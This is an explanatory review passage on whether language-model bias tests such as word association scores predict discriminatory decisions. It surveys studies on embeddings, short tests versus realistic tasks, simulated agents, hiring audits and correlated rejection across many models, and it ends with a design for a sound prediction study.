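Researchers could test this by choosing many sets of names and words and, for each set, running the word association test 50 times and the decision test 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation. If sets with higher average scores also had more biased decisions, consistency within a conversation could not be the reason. Researchers could also place a ready-made list before the decision, stereotyped in half the runs and balanced in the other half. Comparing the two halves would show how much the list itself affects the decision.

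The main runs in 2024 used separate prompts for the word association and decision tests, and their results suggest that word association scores only weakly predict biased decisions. Asian applicants had one of the most biased hiring scores, although the word association score for Asian family names was nearly neutral. The words "black" and "white" had a far higher word association score but a less biased decision score. However, the hiring prompts used accents and job status while the word lists used names and pleasantness, so the two tests measured slightly different things.

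Bai and colleagues found the same relation in two smaller experiments. With GPT-4's random variation minimized, an increase of 1 in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 9. With Llama 3 8B, it multiplied them by about 2.6, but the confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 6.1, and only 133 of 210 answers were usable. Both experiments again put the tasks in one conversation, so the same objection applies. Bai and colleagues call the correlation "primarily" a "sanity check" and leave open whether the scores predict other kinds of decision.

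### Earlier tests of embeddings and applications

Before chatbots, developers usually built a separate program for each task on top of general-purpose embeddings or a pre-trained model. Researchers could measure bias in the underlying model and in the finished program, and test whether the two were correlated.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias scores predict errors across hundreds of trained models. They altered word embeddings to make them more or less biased on the Word Embedding Association Test, then built each version into a program and measured its errors. Some programs detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. Others worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and a biased one may fail to link "she" to the farmer in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming".

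No task showed a clear positive correlation between the embedding test and application bias across all combinations of test and method, as it should have if the test predicted that bias. The best result was a moderate positive correlation on the pronoun task for embeddings made with word2vec, but embeddings made with fastText showed no reliable correlation on the same task. For hate speech in English, there was no overall relation, and in one analysis the correlation was positive or negative depending on how the researchers had altered the embeddings.

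*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared two association measures with four application measures for gender, race and religion. It covered 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, with 11 positive and 13 negative.

Bai and colleagues reply that such studies compared tests with mismatched content, which hid the relation. Some older evidence supports them. In the study by Cao and colleagues, one association measure used pleasant and unpleasant words, while three of the four outcomes concerned toxic language. When the researchers replaced these words with toxic and non-toxic ones, eight of the nine correlations with toxicity rose and the other stayed the same. The correlation between gender bias on the association measure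 and gender bias in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91.

That jump is the most favourable of many comparisons, and most of the correlations were still too weak to be statistically reliable. Only 12 of the models were suitable for generating text, and with so few, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.58 in either direction. However, eight increases out of nine are decent evidence that matching helps.

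Two other studies also suggest that the correlation depends on whether the two measures use matching content. An earlier analysis had found a strong correlation when both measures used the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated it with a different dataset for the association measure, the correlation nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025). *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reanalysed the work of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues using words from the application tests. The correlations for pronouns became moderate to high, but those for hate speech stayed near zero. Matching content therefore seems necessary for prediction in some tasks but not sufficient in all.

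The reply also weakens the case for word association tests, which are appealing because they might reveal problems in decisions nobody has thought to test. If a test predicts only decisions that share its names and words, it is in effect a small sample of those decisions, and a researcher might as well test them directly.

A correlation would also not show that weakening an association makes decisions fairer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reduced bias in a model, trained it further on a new task and found that the improvement could carry over. The tasks included detecting hate speech and predicting people's occupations from short biographies. But Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that reducing bias in the pre-trained model may not help once developers have trained it for a task, and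 that improving the task data is more promising. They also found that simple changes to how often words appeared together in the task data were ineffective with a pre-trained model, so the original model still mattered.

These results are a weak guide to current chatbots, which usually do a task from a prompt without additional training, so there is one less stage at which an association can be lost. But the content of the test can still differ from the content of the task, and that mismatch was a large part of the problem in the older work.

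### Short tests and ordinary writing tasks

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether short bias tests identify the models that are least biased in ordinary use. They call many such tests "trick tests" because researchers designed them to bring out bias rather than to resemble users' questions. Their own short tests were about gender and occupation. In one, a model had to say whether a pronoun ("she" or "he") referred to a physician or a secretary. In another, they gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared how likely it was to continue with male or female words.

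The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a profile of an imaginary customer, and a short text for people learning English. The researchers repeated each task at least 30 times for each of 40 occupations and counted pronouns to see whether the main character was male or female.

They scored the results in three ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same stories. If a model makes every accountant a man and every nurse a woman, the skew (the average lead of men over women) is zero because the two occupations cancel out. But the distance from an even split and the agreement with stereotypes are both as large as possible.

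Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all the short tests, but in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and scoring method. A model picked at random from the three would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. The pattern was similar for four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM.

This is good evidence that someone using a short test can choose the wrong model, but weak evidence that short tests contain no information. Nine overlapping comparisons of three models could not have detected a modest relation. The models are also old, and Lum and colleagues did not use the word association test.

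Results also differed between the realistic tasks. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories did not necessarily write balanced customer profiles, although both tasks concerned the same occupations. Making a test realistic is therefore not enough for it to predict bias in other uses, so a company that uses a model to write customer profiles needs to test it on that task.

### Simulated people who act for themselves

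Some developers use models as agents that make choices, not just to answer questions. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested whether direct questions reveal the biases in such choices. A model invented 100 characters for each group, such as women, Asian people or political conservatives. It then played each character in situations with two options, such as deciding whether to leave home because of a flood warning or, in another, whether to join a protest against official advice.

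For comparison, the researchers described a choice and asked the model which group the person probably belonged to, with "unknown" as a possible answer. They counted in how many of 12 combinations of group and situation there was a reliable difference:

| Model | Direct questions | Choices by simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 11 |

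Of these four models, GPT-3 showed the most explicit bias when asked directly but the fewest differences in its simulated choices, so the direct questions were misleading predictors of discrimination. GPT-3's low count probably reflects limited ability rather than fairness, because most of its characters made the same choice regardless of who they were or what situation they faced.

Some of GPT-4o's differences between racial groups were extreme. Of 100 Asian characters, 99 followed the official advice not to protest, while none of the Black or Native American characters did. A company that used such characters to predict the behavior of customers or voters would get exaggerated stereotypes.

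But these characters do not discriminate against anyone, because they act as members of a group rather than judging its members, as a hiring program does. Differences between the characters may even be partly accurate. Li and colleagues found six cases in which research on real people supported a prediction, such as that women evacuate more often than men, and GPT-4o's characters differed in the expected direction in all six. The research did not allow a comparison of the sizes of the differences.

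As in the workshop test, much of the bias arose when the model described the people. The prompt for each character also asked how likely that person was to evacuate. When the researchers left this out, GPT-4o's flood decisions no longer differed reliably by gender or race. The study is therefore strong evidence that direct questions can miss stereotypes in simulated people, but little evidence about how models treat job applicants.

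### Tests close to real hiring

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff at the European freelance marketplace Malt, comes closer to deployment because it tested a model that the platform uses. The researchers built 10,800 profiles of software developers from realistic skills, pay rates, ratings and work histories, with first names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated each developer's chance of being hired for each of 16 projects on a scale of 10.

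The researchers report very little discrimination against minority groups on average. Poorly matched skills, too little experience and a lack of previous projects on the platform mattered far more than names. But the same qualification could raise one group's score more than another's.

Suppose that long experience adds 1 point to a male applicant's score and 0.6 to a female applicant's, but women start 0.2 points higher. If half of each group has long experience, both groups average 0.5 points above the score of an inexperienced man. Among experienced applicants, men lead by 0.2 points. A client who looks only at the top of the list would see mostly men, although an audit of average scores would find no gap.

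The study used invented profiles, and clients on a marketplace make their own choices after seeing recommendations. To assess the deployed service, researchers would need data on the profiles clients saw and the people they hired. The researchers chose the model partly because the platform uses it, but they wrote their own scoring prompt, which may differ from the product's.

A hiring system can pass or fail a bias test depending on which outcome is measured. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) changed the group signals in applications in nine ways and checked how a ranking program responded. All nine versions passed a test based on how many of the original top ten applicants stayed in the top ten. A measure of ranking quality flagged two of the versions for investigation, but it also flagged the unaltered applications, so a poor result on that measure is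 not necessarily a sign of bias. Researchers who predict "bias in hiring" have to specify in advance which of these outcomes they mean.

### Rejection by many models at once

The harm from a biased hiring model depends partly on whether other employers' models reject the same people, which even an accurate measure of one model's bias doesn't capture. Suppose an applicant has a 50 percent chance of rejection at each of ten employers. If the decisions are independent, the chance of ten rejections is about one in a thousand. If all ten employers use a single model that always gives the same answer, the chance is one in two, although the rejection rate at each employer is the same.

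*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) studied this risk with ten open models from different developers. Each model chose which of two people to call for an interview. The researchers gave one of the two a name and graduation date that suggested a race, gender and age, and left the other unchanged. They covered 76 occupations, swapped the order of the candidates and tested each model before and after alignment training.

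They count a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose that person less than half the time. If the models' preferences were independent and each candidate had an even chance, this would happen to about 1 percent of candidates. These are the actual figures:

| Candidates excluded | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded of eight groups | 2.9% | 12.2% |
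| Most excluded of eight groups | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Most of the increase in the exclusion rate after alignment comes from agreement about qualifications. The aligned models' choices depended more on how well a candidate's skills, degree and previous jobs fitted the vacancy. Every comparison also has a loser, so about half of the candidates would count as excluded if all the models agreed perfectly. A high overall exclusion rate is therefore not evidence of discrimination by itself.

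The differences between groups are better evidence of discrimination, because the researchers changed only the names and dates. After alignment, the models excluded 20.1 percent of the older candidates, compared with 14.5 percent of the younger ones. Alignment made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older candidates on average, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction.

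Bone and colleagues conclude that alignment makes inequality worse. The gap in exclusion rates between the most and least excluded groups did grow after alignment, from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of those rates fell from about 2.9 to about 1.8. The gap in points matters more to the people who lose interviews, though the lower ratio suggests that the models did not become more discriminatory in every sense.

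The same results are a rough check on the word association test. In the 2024 test, models linked "black" and old people with unpleasant words, and women with home rather than work. In the hiring comparisons, models tended to prefer Black, female and younger candidates, so only the age score matched the direction of the hiring preference. This doesn't refute the test, because the two studies used different models and the race score has other problems. But an employer who relied on those scores would have looked for discrimination against the wrong groups on race and gender.

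The amount of exclusion in a real labour market is harder to estimate. In the experiment, all ten models judged the same pair of candidates for the same job. Real applicants face different competitors at each employer, and employers write different instructions and may have people review the results. These differences should reduce exclusion. But many employers may buy the same product, which would make their decisions more alike than those of ten separate models.

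Kline and colleagues found that large American companies differed widely in how they treated Black applicants, so someone whom one company treated unfairly could find a fairer one. If many companies used similar models, applicants could lose that option, even if each model discriminated less than the average recruiter. A word association score for one model cannot measure this risk, because the risk depends on how correlated different models' decisions are.

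### A sound prediction study

Researchers testing whether scores predict decisions must first choose what to compare. Bai and colleagues compared conversations and stereotypes within one model, which may help a developer decide which topics to examine. An employer choosing between models needs a comparison across models on the same topic. A study with 20 models and 20 topics could make both comparisons, but its 400 observations would not be independent, because models from the same company resemble one another and each topic appears 20 times. The analysis has to account for both kinds of dependence.

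The sample must also be large enough to detect a correlation of the likely size. An 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 requires about 85 independent units. A correlation of 0.10, the average between Implicit Association Test scores and human behaviour, requires 782, and there are not that many independent language models. A study across models can therefore detect only fairly strong correlations, and a null result from seven or even 19 models is weak evidence that there is no correlation.

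Researchers also need many decisions from each unit. Suppose models' true gaps in interview rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a researcher collects 50 decisions per group from each model, and interview rates are near 50 percent, chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 10 points to the measured gaps. A true correlation of 0.50 would then be measured as only about 0.22, compared with about 0.45 if the researcher collected 800 decisions per group.

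The scores and decisions should come from fresh conversations, with new word lists and no names in common between the two tasks. For the decisions, researchers should keep the applications the same and swap the names. They should also vary the order of candidates, allow ties and report refusals separately. Ideally, one team would produce the scores and another the decisions, and neither would see the other's results until both had finished.

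The word association test should then have to predict decisions better than simpler methods do. The most obvious of these is a short trial of the decision itself, such as 100 applications with swapped names. If this trial predicts the model's later hiring decisions better than 100 word association prompts do, an employer has no reason to use the word association test for that purpose. A second method is to use the average bias of earlier models on the same topic, which requires no testing of the new model. The researchers should settle on the prediction formula using one set of models and check it on models released afterwards, since almost any formula can fit the data that produced it.

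Such a study would connect test scores to decisions under controlled conditions. To connect them to a deployed system's decisions, an employer could randomly hide names and other group signals from its screening model in half of applications. Comparing the groups' interview rates with and without these signals would show how much they affect real decisions. Tracking the applicants through to job offers and pay would show whether lost interviews led to lost jobs or later steps made up for them. If several employers did this and shared their results, researchers could see whether the employers' models rejected the same people.
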